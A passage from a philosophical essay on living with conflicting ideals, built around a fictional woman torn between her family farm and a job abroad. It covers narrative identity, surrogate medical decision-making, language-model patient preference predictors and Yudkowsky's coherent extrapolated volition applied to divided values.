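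The same research points to a danger in settling conflicts by reasoning from a person's own values. Studies have found a weak to moderate link between suicide risk and the feeling of being a burden to others. A person with that feeling who asks what would be best for her family may sincerely but wrongly conclude that they would be better off without her. Nobody should try to settle a conflict of this kind by comparing life stories. The person needs help from a clinician straight away.

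### Elyn Saks and real fragmentation

Defences of ambivalence can make a divided self sound too comfortable. Mackenzie and Poltera counter this with the experience of Elyn Saks, a professor of law and psychiatry who has schizophrenia and has spent time in psychiatric hospitals. In her memoir she describes psychosis as losing the centre from which she takes things in and judges them. Every sight, sound and memory reaches her with the same force, and she can't tell which matter. One of her recurring delusions was that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts.

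During these episodes Saks can't order her experience in time or recognise what she does as her own. Mackenzie and Poltera conclude that people need to integrate their experience into some kind of self-narrative to live well and govern themselves. Saks's agency clearly broke down, but the breakdown was nothing like Ana's conflict. Ana can say what each of her ideals requires, remember when she acted on it, and predict what she would regret. Saks can't compare two ideals at all during a psychotic episode. Her case shows that a person badly needs a point of view from which to see her conflicts, but it doesn't show whether she needs to end them.

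Saks also had a conflict much more like Ana's. When she entered hospital during her studies at Oxford, she wondered whether she was a patient or a student, and whether she belonged in group therapy or in the library. She wanted above all to be "healthy and whole", and she believed that medication would keep her from being her authentic self. It took her years to accept that she needed it. According to Mackenzie and Poltera, she did so by accepting the illness as part of who she was, which let her see the drugs as helping her to be the person she wanted to be. Medication, analysis and loyal friends also helped her a great deal, and her memoir gives only her own view of her recovery. Still, picturing herself without the illness seems to have made it harder for her to get well.

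This is why Mackenzie and Poltera think Schechtman's constraints are too strict, although they agree that not just any story will do. Schechtman would use the reality constraint to dismiss the delusional parts of a psychotic person's story. Mackenzie and Poltera distinguish the delusion from the fact of having it. Saks has not killed anyone, and her story shouldn't claim that she has, but it would be inaccurate if it left out that she sometimes believes it. They also reject Schechtman's view that a trait someone can't articulate is less fully his. The man who is hostile to his brother without knowing it has no control over his hostility, but it is central to who he is. They think Schechtman confuses a person's identity with her autonomy, the ability to examine her motives and govern herself by the results.

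They would allow a self-narrative to consist of overlapping and even conflicting fragments. In their view, a story of illness still succeeds if it restores the person's sense that she acts for her own reasons and lasts through time, and if it helps her make sense of what has happened to her. Ana's divided life easily meets this standard. She also need not discount an ideal because she is bad at explaining it. Even if she can give six reasons for going abroad and can say of the farm only that she would hate to see someone else's car in the yard, the farm may matter to her just as much.

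Van Gils looks for the same boundary by considering dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has separate identities that may not share memories. He thinks someone with this condition will find it hard to deliberate because her values and memories aren't connected and she can't reach all of them when she needs them, not because she lacks unity. He sets no exact threshold, since people differ in how much disunity they can tolerate and still work out what to do.

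### Exploring the conflict

Van Gils proposes the *exploration ideal* as an alternative to the unification ideal for people with lasting conflicts. He observes that people don't fully know themselves, so they often can't tell in advance whether a way of living will suit them. But they do respond to what they do and imagine, for instance with relief, boredom or an upset stomach. A person who explores uses these responses to find out who she wants to be and is able to be.

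Van Gils describes a woman from an orthodox religious family who discovers that she is a lesbian. Each side of her life condemns the other, and she can neither reconcile them nor willingly give one up. She first asks whether this conflict is itself part of who she is, and she may decide that it is. If she has no wish to change this, van Gils would say that she has practical orientation, and with it the satisfaction with oneself that Frankfurt thought only undivided people could have.

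His longer example is less clear-cut. Anne is finishing a doctorate in chemistry and is worn out by long days in the laboratory. She has started reading fantasy novels again and wonders whether she should have been a writer. Some of her doubt may come from tiredness, and she was delighted when a journal accepted her paper. She plans to do a short internship at a scientific journal, take an evening writing course, and apply for research posts to see whether an offer pleases her or feels like a burden. She may end up preferring one life, or she may find that she wants both, and stay in science and write in her free time without ever settling which matters more.

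A person can fail at this in opposite ways. She can start with a fixed idea of who she is and force everything she feels to fit it, which van Gils calls predisposed deliberation. Someone who keeps pushing past her limits until she is ill may be doing this. Or a person can give every passing mood so much authority that she never commits to anything. Van Gils treats feelings as suggestions. If Ana feels sick on the morning of her flight, she should ask what the feeling is about, since she may only be afraid of flying, and she can judge it by her ideals as she would any other impulse.

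If she concludes that the division is hers, she looks for ways to express both sides. One is what the philosopher Hili Razinsky calls a compromise action. For example, a parent whose meeting clashes with her child's school performance might attend an hour of each. She will be dissatisfied as a parent and as a colleague, but she will have expressed both commitments. Another is to alternate between the two sides, which Van Gils thinks is possible because a deep commitment can survive an occasional action against it.

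The philosopher Logi Gunnarsson's main example of alternating between two ideals shows the limits of alternating better than its promise. Brasco is an FBI agent who has been undercover in the New York mafia for so long that he has come to share its values. Gunnarsson suggests that he could lead two lives for a time, for instance as an agent in Los Angeles during the week and a mobster in Berlin at weekends. This would perhaps let Brasco express himself fully, but an agent's work is to stop what mobsters do, and his weekday work wouldn't make up for robbing people in Berlin. Alternating therefore works only if the two lives don't undo each other or harm other people.

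In some conflicts, a person can't alternate between the two ideals. Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter or spare her. Van Gils also discusses a case from the philosopher Susan Wolf, in which a mother must decide whether to hide her son from the police when an innocent man will go to prison in his place. He thinks such a person can at least imagine each course in detail and see how she responds. He admits that people do this badly, because they leave out much of the context and imagine the next few days better than the next few years. Imagining the options helps somewhat, but anyone who has time to try them out should do that instead.

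### A rule of thumb for Ana

These arguments suggest that Ana, who has some time, can leave the conflict unresolved as long as she can act on one ideal without undoing what she does for the other, and can still describe fairly what the other requires of her. The first condition guards against the paralysis that worried Frankfurt. The second guards against the Rat Man's solution and the loss of contact with one's own values that Saks and van Gils describe.

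| What to look at | Ana can live with the conflict | The conflict is disabling her |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | She works for one ideal for months at a time, and the results last | She accepts the post on Monday and withdraws on Friday |
| The ideal she isn't acting on | She can explain why it matters to her | She can act only if nobody mentions it |
| How she is | She is sad at predictable times, such as harvest | She can't sleep or work, or she drives herself until she is ill |
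| The people around her | They know what she will do and for how long | They rearrange their lives whenever she changes her mind |

Nobody meets every criterion every week, so the judge should look at a few months before deciding whether Ana must choose between the two ideals. A bad winter or a good fortnight isn't enough evidence.

Suppose she proposes to go abroad for two years while her parents keep the deed and her cousin rents the farm. She will come home for two weeks each summer, and she promises to tell everyone her plans six months before the two years are up. Judged strictly, she fails by both of her standards, since a loyal daughter would have taken over the farm and an independent one wouldn't have promised anything. But nothing she does abroad damages the farm, and her cousin can plan. If she does good work there and can still talk to her father about the hay without lying or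 rushing home, she can live with the conflict, perhaps coming home after two years and leaving again at 50.

But if Ana flew home every second weekend, she would repeat the mistake that Ventham and Coninx foresee for Aoife, and her cousin would never know who was in charge. The arrangement would also fail if her cousin refused to invest in land he might lose, or if her father's health meant he couldn't wait two years. Ana would then face something closer to Wolf's mother's choice and have to sign one of the papers.

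She can do that without pretending to have found out who she really is. Coates's view lets her act on one desire now and still identify with the other. She needs sufficient reasons for the action, which can be ordinary ones, such as which choice is easier to reverse and who would suffer most from it. If living with both ideals has exhausted her, she may also commit to one for the sake of peace. That is a good reason to stop deliberating, but it isn't evidence that the ideal she gave up was never hers.

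## Continuing the story of someone who cannot decide

Ana can live with her conflict only while she is conscious and able to make arrangements. Suppose that a week before both offers run out, she overturns a quad bike on the farm and falls into a coma. Her parents, her friend and her old boss all know that she was torn. Medicine has rules for letting other people decide for an unconscious patient. One proposal is that they should choose as if continuing the patient's life story.

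### Deciding as the patient would have decided

The court cases of Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan helped patients in the United States win the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the order of steps that ethicists and courts generally accept. If the patient left an advance directive, a document saying how she wants to be treated, doctors follow it. If she didn't, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes a *substituted judgment*, deciding as she would have. If nobody knows enough about her values to do that, the surrogate decides according to her best interests. An infant, or anyone else who has never been able to decide, has no past choices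 to go on, so the surrogate goes straight to best interests.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances, if she could choose, with a moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose the same. The usual reason for the moral claim is respect for autonomy. Doctors would have to accept Ana's decision if she were awake, so they should come as close to it as they can while she isn't.

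In Ana's case, one part can hold without the other. Perhaps she would have signed the deed on the last afternoon, because she was tired and her father was standing there with a pen. If she had signed, other people would have had to respect her signature because it was hers. But they don't have to respect one she never gave, even if she would probably have given it out of tiredness. Defenders of substituted judgment can say that they mean the choice she would have made on reflection, but on reflection she was undecided.

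### The surrogate as narrator

The philosopher Jeffrey Blustein gives narrative a larger role in *Choosing for Others as Continuing a Life Story* (1999). He starts from an objection to advance directives: on some theories, a person survives only if enough of her memories and character do, so a patient with severe dementia may not be the person who signed the document. Blustein concedes that this would be a serious threat if the issue were Schechtman's reidentification question, but like her he thinks we usually care about the characterization question instead. On his "continuer view", when a patient can no longer carry on her own story, a surrogate can continue it for her.

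On this view, a surrogate still has to respect the facts. Blustein sets guidelines for seeing another person as she is and links them to Schechtman's reality constraint.

A surrogate who continues a patient's story may decide differently from one who predicts what the patient would choose. A man who panics at the sight of needles might refuse an operation if someone asked him, although he has spent ten years looking after his health so that he can see his grandchildren grow up. A surrogate who predicted his answer would refuse for him, whereas one who continued his story would consent. Consenting seems better, and continuing the story works here because the man's life clearly supports one choice.

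Ana's mother could continue her story as a homecoming, and her old boss could continue it as an emancipation. Both would be faithful to the facts. The ethicist Mark Kuczewski had already argued, in *Whose will is it, anyway?*, that certain acts aimed at the future are binding in a way that helps unify a person's story. Signing a directive is the obvious example. If Ana had promised her father to take the farm, or had accepted the post, a surrogate could start from that commitment. She has done neither, so Blustein's surrogate has two stories to continue and no instruction from her about which to choose.

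### The whole life and the present patient

Philosophers disagree sharply about how far a person's past story should govern her treatment once she has dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student found remarkably happy. She reads, or at least turns the pages, and enjoys painting. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

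Dworkin thinks respecting Margo requires following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values become a reality. Someone who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's painting serves only her experiential interests. Her critical interest was in not ending her life like this, and Dworkin thinks she still has that interest, though she has forgotten it, and that it still matters more than her experiential interests.

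Integrity is central to Dworkin's argument. He thinks we respect people's choices because they let people shape their lives by their own character. If the reason were instead that people usually know best what is good for them, nobody would have much reason to follow Margo's old document, since she couldn't have known how content she would be. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin had already distinguished between considering the demented person as she is now and considering her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. What is best for her now may not make that life better as a whole.

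The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sees no use in serving interests a patient no longer has, because a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death while the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. She also doubts that most people want their lives to form a coherent narrative, since many take things a day at a time and adjust to what comes. If she is right, Dworkin's argument, like the method Ana considered, applies only to people who care about their lives as a whole, and Strawson, for one, says he does not. Signing a directive would be some evidence of that concern, but people also sign directives because they fear pain.

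In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's assumption that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests or act as autonomous people. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to carry out one's values in daily life. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to plan a visit to her daughter and still care deeply about her. Jaworska thinks valuing something doesn't require any grasp of one's life as a whole. As long as a patient can value, her present values should guide her treatment, and part of the surrogate's job is to help her act on them.

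In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska considers a patient who can no longer value anything but still has a strong interest in staying alive. Before her decline, the patient had a serious interest in keeping her life story intact. Jaworska argues that a few years of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a story that has otherwise gone well, so the interest in survival should take priority. Dworkin could answer that some people care about the ending more than anything else. Even so, Jaworska offers a useful corrective by treating narrative integrity as one good to weigh against others.

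David DeGrazia tries to use the life story itself to strengthen the link between the earlier and later selves. If someone had seen her future dementia as a true stage of her life, he suggests, she would have more reason to care what happened to her then. Jaworska replies that we can't gain this kind of stake in anyone's future by writing them into our own story, since a deluded person might write in a stranger.

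Suppose Ana wakes from the coma with permanent brain damage. She knows her parents, is happy feeding the animals, and does not remember wanting to leave. Dworkin would have the surrogate consult the values she held before the accident, but those values were divided, so respecting the integrity of her earlier life would not settle where she should live. Jaworska's answer is more helpful. Ana cares about the animals and her father now, and that is a good reason for her to stay on the farm. Her mother would be wrong to conclude that Ana had been a loyal daughter underneath all along, because the accident removed one of her ideals without revealing which was deeper.

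### How well relatives predict

Most surrogates have to rely on what they know of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin.

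That is better than guessing, but a coin toss would be right half the time about whether the patient wanted a treatment. The patients could also speak for themselves, and their wishes about an imagined illness might have changed in a real one. So the studies measure how well relatives know someone's stated opinions, and a surrogate needs to know more than that.

Making these decisions is also hard on surrogates. *Proxy Decision Makers May Have Lasting Emotional Burden*, a *HealthDay* story, describes a 2011 review by Wendler and the ethicist Annette Rid that covered 40 studies and 2,854 surrogates. Many surrogates felt the effects for months, and some for years. A story in which the patient "would have wanted this" can ease that burden, but the relief also gives Ana's mother a strong reason to settle on such a story quickly and hold on to it, whether or not it is true.

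### Seeing one's own values in someone else's true self

Ana's mother may also be sincerely mistaken about which side of Ana was the real one. In the first experiment of Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second experiment repeated this finding and showed that observers' judgements depended on their own moral values. Two people who heard the same facts could therefore name opposite sides of the same person as the real one.

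The third experiment tested another explanation, that people think the true self lies in feelings and that beliefs are only learned on top of them, or the reverse. Newman and colleagues found that people saw the true self on the side they approved of, whether a belief or a feeling was behind the behaviour.

The tendency seems to be widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it among people with a low opinion of human nature and in three cultures that emphasise relationships over individuality. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) describe five experiments in which belief in a good true self also changed what observers thought a person valued, and whether they thought he had shown weakness of will. This is awkward for substituted judgment, because a surrogate has to say what the patient valued, and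 the observers' moral views affected their judgments about what a person valued.

Knobe's example of a torn person is Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who encouraged others to resist homosexual desires and felt those desires himself. According to Knobe, as reported by the University of Oxford's blog Practical Ethics, members of the public tend to see the real Pierpont in his desires, while most philosophers see him in the commitments he stands behind. A reply by the writer Noah Millman, reproduced in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), is closer to how Ana sees herself. Millman would bet that Pierpont sees his real self as "the one in conflict".

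In these experiments, strangers read short descriptions, mostly about clearly moral matters. Someone who has known Ana for forty years has much more to go on, and independence isn't a moral virtue in the way that honesty is. But her parents think a good daughter stays, and her old boss probably thinks wasting a talent is a kind of wrong. Neither would feel biased, because Ana's true self would seem obvious to them. Anyone who continues her story should therefore say beforehand which ending he would like, and then name something that would persuade him she wanted the other. If he can't name anything, he is describing his own wishes rather than hers. It would also help if someone who hopes for the opposite ending checked the story.

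### Predicting choices from a patient's own words

Because relatives are often wrong, Rid and Wendler proposed a computerized patient preference predictor in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts. It would survey many people about which treatments they want, then estimate one patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that a decision about Ana should rest on her own reasons, not on what other 40-year-old surveyors prefer.

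Brian Earp and colleagues responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They suggested further training a large language model on material from the individual patient, such as her emails and posts, so that it could estimate what she would have chosen.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer several critics. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that language models sometimes take incompatible positions when a question is worded differently. They also argued that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues accept the first objection, but they note that humans are also affected by wording and hope better methods will reduce the problem. They say the second depends on what "understanding"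 means, and agree that the models are unlikely to have it if it requires an inner experience of grasping something.

Nobody can fully check such a prediction. The patient can't confirm it now, and she may die without ever being able to. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues point out that the same is true of a spouse's predictions, and they propose comparing prediction methods on people who can still answer. This is reasonable for treatment choices but less useful for Ana, because the comparison needs a definite answer to check predictions against, and she had none.

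Marchegiani poses a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient left good evidence of her wishes, the surrogate can use it directly and doesn't need the model. If she didn't, the model has nothing to learn from. This is a little too neat, since the evidence may be scattered across ten years of emails, more than a relative could read in a night. A model might at least find the relevant ones. But a person who could check those emails would then base the decision on them, and the prediction would add little.

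Researchers have tested parts of the idea, though not the proposal itself. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a full prototype. Starke, Jox and others came closest in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest. The best model was right 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three versions did better than the people's own partners. But the models learned from survey answers, not from anything the people had written.

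Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, now an old language model, samples of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict the rest. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and in one experiment its accuracy stopped improving after ten sample questions. An earlier report by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes the patients as synthetic, constructed from real patients' choices. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do with someone whose wishes are unusual.

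Evidence from moral choices is less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict the person's other decisions. The examples hardly helped. Much simpler programs fitted to the same 20 decisions were right 82 per cent of the time when people had to pick a patient and 76 per cent when they could also be undecided, so the examples did contain information about the individual that the language models failed to use.

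The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a newer prototype that learns a person's preferences by taking them through imagined medical situations. Its developers report that it agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time, but do not say how many there were. More interestingly, it is meant to show users where their values conflict. Someone who is awake could use that to think about the conflict, and could correct the program when it was wrong.

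A model trained on Ana's emails to predict her would probably learn much more about her as an independent person than as a loyal daughter, and more computing power wouldn't fix this. She has lived with her parents for seven years and talks to them at breakfast, so she rarely writes to them. She writes to her friend in the city and to people at her old firm. Someone could correct for this by giving the farm more weight, but Ana hadn't decided how much weight it should have.

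### What a narrator could decide for Ana

Ana's doctors first need to know how to treat her, and her conflict may not affect the answer. If she has a fair chance of recovery, both of her ideals favour treatment, since she can neither farm nor survey while unconscious. Her surrogate can then consent without saying who she really was.

If the doctors become sure that Ana will never wake, the encyclopedia's point that substituted judgment suits unconscious patients best applies to her, because she would have no new interests that could conflict with the old ones. If she had told both her mother and her friend, after visiting a neighbour on a ventilator, that she would never want to be kept alive like that, the remark would belong in every version of her story, and her surrogate could act on it. He should be much more suspicious of an argument that the independent person would hate to depend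 on a machine, or that the loyal daughter wouldn't want to be a burden. Each argument takes a side in Ana's conflict, and the second could lead a family to end a life for its own relief.

The farm and the post are different. A narrator could defensibly protect both for a while. He could ask the firm to keep the job open for three months and suggest that the cousin rent the land for a season. Both steps serve what Ana cared about, and she could reverse them when she woke. He shouldn't accept the deed for her, even if he has the legal power, or tell the firm that she had decided to stay. Either would settle a question she had left open, and she would wake up bound by his decision.

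The evidence might be stronger than this. In the first version of her case, the diary, the phone calls and the six weeks away suggest that Ana had mistaken worry about her father for a wish to farm. Her friend could find all of that without her help, and could fairly conclude that it points towards leaving. But the reasoning had authority for Ana because she could consider it while she still held both ideals, and accept it or find a mistake in it. She can do neither while she is unconscious. The friend should write down what he found and show it to her later.

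Delay may be impossible if the firm needs someone by Friday or her father's back forces him to sell. The narrator can't prevent this, and he needn't blame himself or her for it. He can control the account that people give afterwards. If the post goes to somebody else, it would be accurate to say that the firm filled it while Ana was in hospital, but false to say that she had come home for good, even if she never contradicts it.

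If Ana dies undecided, whoever speaks at her funeral will feel the strongest pressure to choose an ending. Her mother may want to hear about the daughter who came back, and her colleagues about the surveyor they lost to the farm. A speaker who cared about accuracy would mention both the field notebooks and the sagging gates, and say that Ana hadn't made up her mind.

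## Using story coherence to extrapolate a person's values

Ana's surrogate would ask what she would have chosen as the person she was. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI instead work out what people would want if they knew more and were closer to their own ideals, which he calls their *extrapolated volition*. The "coherent" in the proposal's full name, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), refers to agreement between different people's wishes, not to whether one person's life makes a unified story. Still, the AI would have to extrapolate individuals' wishes somehow before it could look for agreement among them, and some of those people would be as torn as Ana. So suppose that Ana never got on the quad bike, both offers are still open, and a system far better informed than her mother tries to work out what she would want.

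### Fred's hatred and Ana's ideals

In the 2004 paper, Fred wants to kill Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI checks this hope by predicting whether it will last, and finds that it will get stronger over the years. It also predicts that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. More generally, Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out which desires a person would want it to consider before working out what follows from those desires.

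All of this counts against killing Steve, because Fred has no ideal of himself as someone who hates. For Ana, each step supports both staying and leaving. The AI predicts that her loyalty will grow if she stays and that her independence will grow if she leaves. If it weakens her wish to leave, she settles on the farm and is glad to be rid of the restlessness. If it weakens her wish to stay, she settles abroad and is just as glad. If it asks which wish she wants it to count, she says both.

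Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds a difficulty even in cases like Fred's. Someone may want a co-worker to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire. Since both are just desires, it is unclear why the second should decide what the ideal version of him is like. One answer is that people care more about what kind of person they are than about their passing impulses. That supports what the AI does with Fred, but it can't help with Ana, because both of her wishes are about what kind of person to be.

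In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, Yudkowsky describes extrapolating one person's values as giving her more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge and self-control. He adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, which he leaves open.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The 2004 paper offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable a wish is. It is low if the AI can tell whether you will want a banana tomorrow, and higher if the AI can tell only that there is a 30 per cent chance you will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. You would readily agree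 with a short-distance wish once someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after a long education. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you. Fred's rejection of his plan is a medium-distance wish.

Ana's conflict could be spread or muddle, and the two call for different treatment. It is spread if she would be content in whichever life she entered and nobody can say in advance which one that will be. In that case she can hardly choose badly. It is muddle if she would feel like a deserter abroad and a captive on the farm, and then a friend who cared about her would look for a choice she could reverse. Rival ideals tend to produce muddle because each condemns what the other asks for. But a person can lose touch with the ideal she didn't follow, as Parfit's Russian did, and then the muddle disappears even though nobody has resolved the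 conflict.

Not knowing what kind of person to be adds to spread, with "everything depending on who you decide to be when you grow up," as Yudkowsky puts it. He also describes the opposite effect. Someone may be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, yet she would certainly move to Australia if she were nicer. Ana's case may be similar. If more patience with both her parents and herself would predictably lead her to set up as a surveyor in the valley, her two ideals would matter less than they seem to.

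### What the AI should do with a divided person

When the extrapolation diverges, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He was writing about the future of humankind, but he later applied the same idea to a single extrapolated human. If the extrapolation has several "attractors", stable end points a person might reach depending on how things go, the AI should keep the acceptable routes open rather than choose between them. He wrote in 2004 that when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely instead of guessing.

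He also thinks the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today can grasp. That is a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it now. By the same rule, Ana's future selves might have enough authority to warn her against a contract she could never leave, but not enough to tell her to farm.

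In the same paper, after two days' thought, Yudkowsky moved these rules from the AI's starting instructions to a list of features that people might want later, though he kept the ban on forcing an answer. He worried that rules built on compromise would make it too hard to replace a flawed first design with a much better one.

The later account has an example closer in scale to Ana's case. A man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky suggests several ways to help him. We could give him whatever he picks when he sees all three, or whatever he would enjoy most. We could let him choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Or we could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences run in a circle. If that answer varies wildly with how we explain the circle to him, we should go back to the simpler ways.

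For Ana, checking for poison would mean reading the deed for hidden debts and making sure the firm can pay her. This is modest help, and someone who believes in life stories may think a powerful AI could do better by choosing the future that makes the most coherent story. Coherence could enter an extrapolation in at least four places.

### As evidence of what Ana cares about

The least controversial use of story coherence is as evidence of what a person values. An AI trying to find out what Ana cares about can look at her diary, her notebooks and years of phone bills, and prefer the explanation that makes sense of most of them. Ana used her own story this way when she found that worry about her father might explain her longing for home. Coherence has authority here because she can check the evidence and accept the explanation while still holding both ideals. Coherence sometimes favors one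 ideal, but in the version of her case where both pulls persist, the best explanation is that she holds both.

The method also applies widely, because the AI can explain an Episodic's conduct even if she never sees her life as a story. It stops working for people who have little past to explain. Yudkowsky worries that an infant extrapolated alone might not develop into a human being at all, because the idea that infants are destined to become people is found in their parents and genes, not in a six-month-old's mind.

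An AI that favors unified accounts too strongly could misuse this evidence, because the most unified account of Ana would treat either the notebooks or the hired man as noise. A better rule would be to prefer the account that predicts what she does next, even if it makes a worse story.

### As a rule for each step

Coherence could also govern how the extrapolation proceeds. The AI would let the simulated Ana change only by steps that she could understand as gains before taking them, once she had heard the reasons. Yudkowsky similarly says that an extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self". The AI can ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more, then ask that wiser self the same question, and keep track of how far it has moved from your current self. It can't start with the answer of an ideally wise person. This rule applies Taylor's reasoning in transitions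 to a simulated future.

It matters that the earlier self does the judging, because, as Carlsmith points out, a person who has been changed by a process can easily end up approving of it. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would probably look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned what matters. An Ana who had been hypnotised into loving the farm could tell a moving story about how she came home. The rule excludes the hypnosis because Ana would not have recognised it beforehand as a reason.

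The rule is the strongest reason to give coherence authority, but it doesn't settle which of her two ideals Ana should follow. She can reach either the farm or the post abroad by steps she finds reasonable. The rule also doesn't exclude all bad routes, since many small steps may lead somewhere she would have refused to go. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knew this might decline to read it, even if she would find each chapter persuasive. A careful designer would therefore show Ana the whole route at the start, as well as the next step.

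The real Ana might also never see these steps. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would do harm, because people would start asking their own extrapolations what to think instead of working it out themselves. He wants it to "shut up and help". In that case only simulated Anas would hear the reasons, and the real one would never assent. The rule's scope is also narrower, since it works only for someone who can weigh reasons. A person who refuses to consider anything new would always stay where she is.

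### As a tie-breaker

A designer might accept all this and use story coherence only to break ties. This passes the test of selection whenever the coherence scores differ, but Ana's corrected stories showed how little a difference would mean. She could produce one by practicing one of the stories or improving its last sentence. If the story of leaving won because it had the better theme, she could hardly accept that as a reason from the standpoint of a loyal daughter.

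Yudkowsky suggests a simpler way to settle ties between people. If two friends want juice, but you can bring only one kind and no kind suits both, you could look for one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind much, and use a coin flip or something similar to decide whose preference wins. A coin flip has an advantage over a coherence score because nobody would mistake its result for a discovery about who Ana is.

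The difference between using a coherence scale and flipping a coin matters more as the number of people grows. If coherence scales favour independence, as the lower scores of the students in Turkey might suggest, an AI that used one to break millions of ties could tip undecided people all over the world toward independence, while a coin would send about half of them each way.

### As a sign of when to stop

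Coherence may be most useful at the end of the extrapolation. Carlsmith finds he can never say when an idealized self has thought enough. Suppose that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after checking each other's reasoning for a thousand years. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have caught another mistake.

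A designer could stop the extrapolation when Ana can no longer follow the story of how her later selves developed. This is less arbitrary than stopping after a set number of steps, because Ana can't accept results that she can't understand. The rule would not choose between her ideals, but it would help determine how far to trust a choice made by a later Ana. To work for Episodics, it must depend on whether Ana can follow the reasons for the changes, not on whether she feels that the later woman is herself.

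But people may stop the extrapolation too early if they confuse what they can't understand with what they dislike. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. They would have hated what they saw, but they would have understood it. So the extrapolation should continue past the point where Ana is shocked, at least if someone could explain to her why she changed. Once no explanation would mean anything to her, it should stop, or at most be used only for warnings.

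### A hundred extrapolations of Ana

To see how these uses combine, suppose a system models Ana in detail and simulates her future 100 times, giving her the same facts and the same years to think each time. The runs differ only in things the system can't predict, such as her mood on the day she hears an argument or which friend calls. In 52 runs she ends up favouring the farm, in 45 the post abroad, and in 3 something else.

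The system then applies a coherence filter, which throws out every run in which the final Ana can't explain how she came to her view, for example because she decided in a temper and never thought about it again. It also looks for anything the runs have in common.

| Where the simulated Ana ends up | All runs | Runs that pass the filter | Runs that share one regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours staying | 52 | 48 | 50 |
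| Favours leaving | 45 | 41 | 43 |
| Favours neither | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 94 |

The filter removes nine runs and leaves the split almost unchanged, with 53 per cent for staying and 45 per cent for leaving. It has little effect because an Ana who has spent years thinking about either the farm or leaving can explain her choice. A stricter filter requiring a close fit with her past might change the figures, but the result would then depend on whether the designers counted her childhood.

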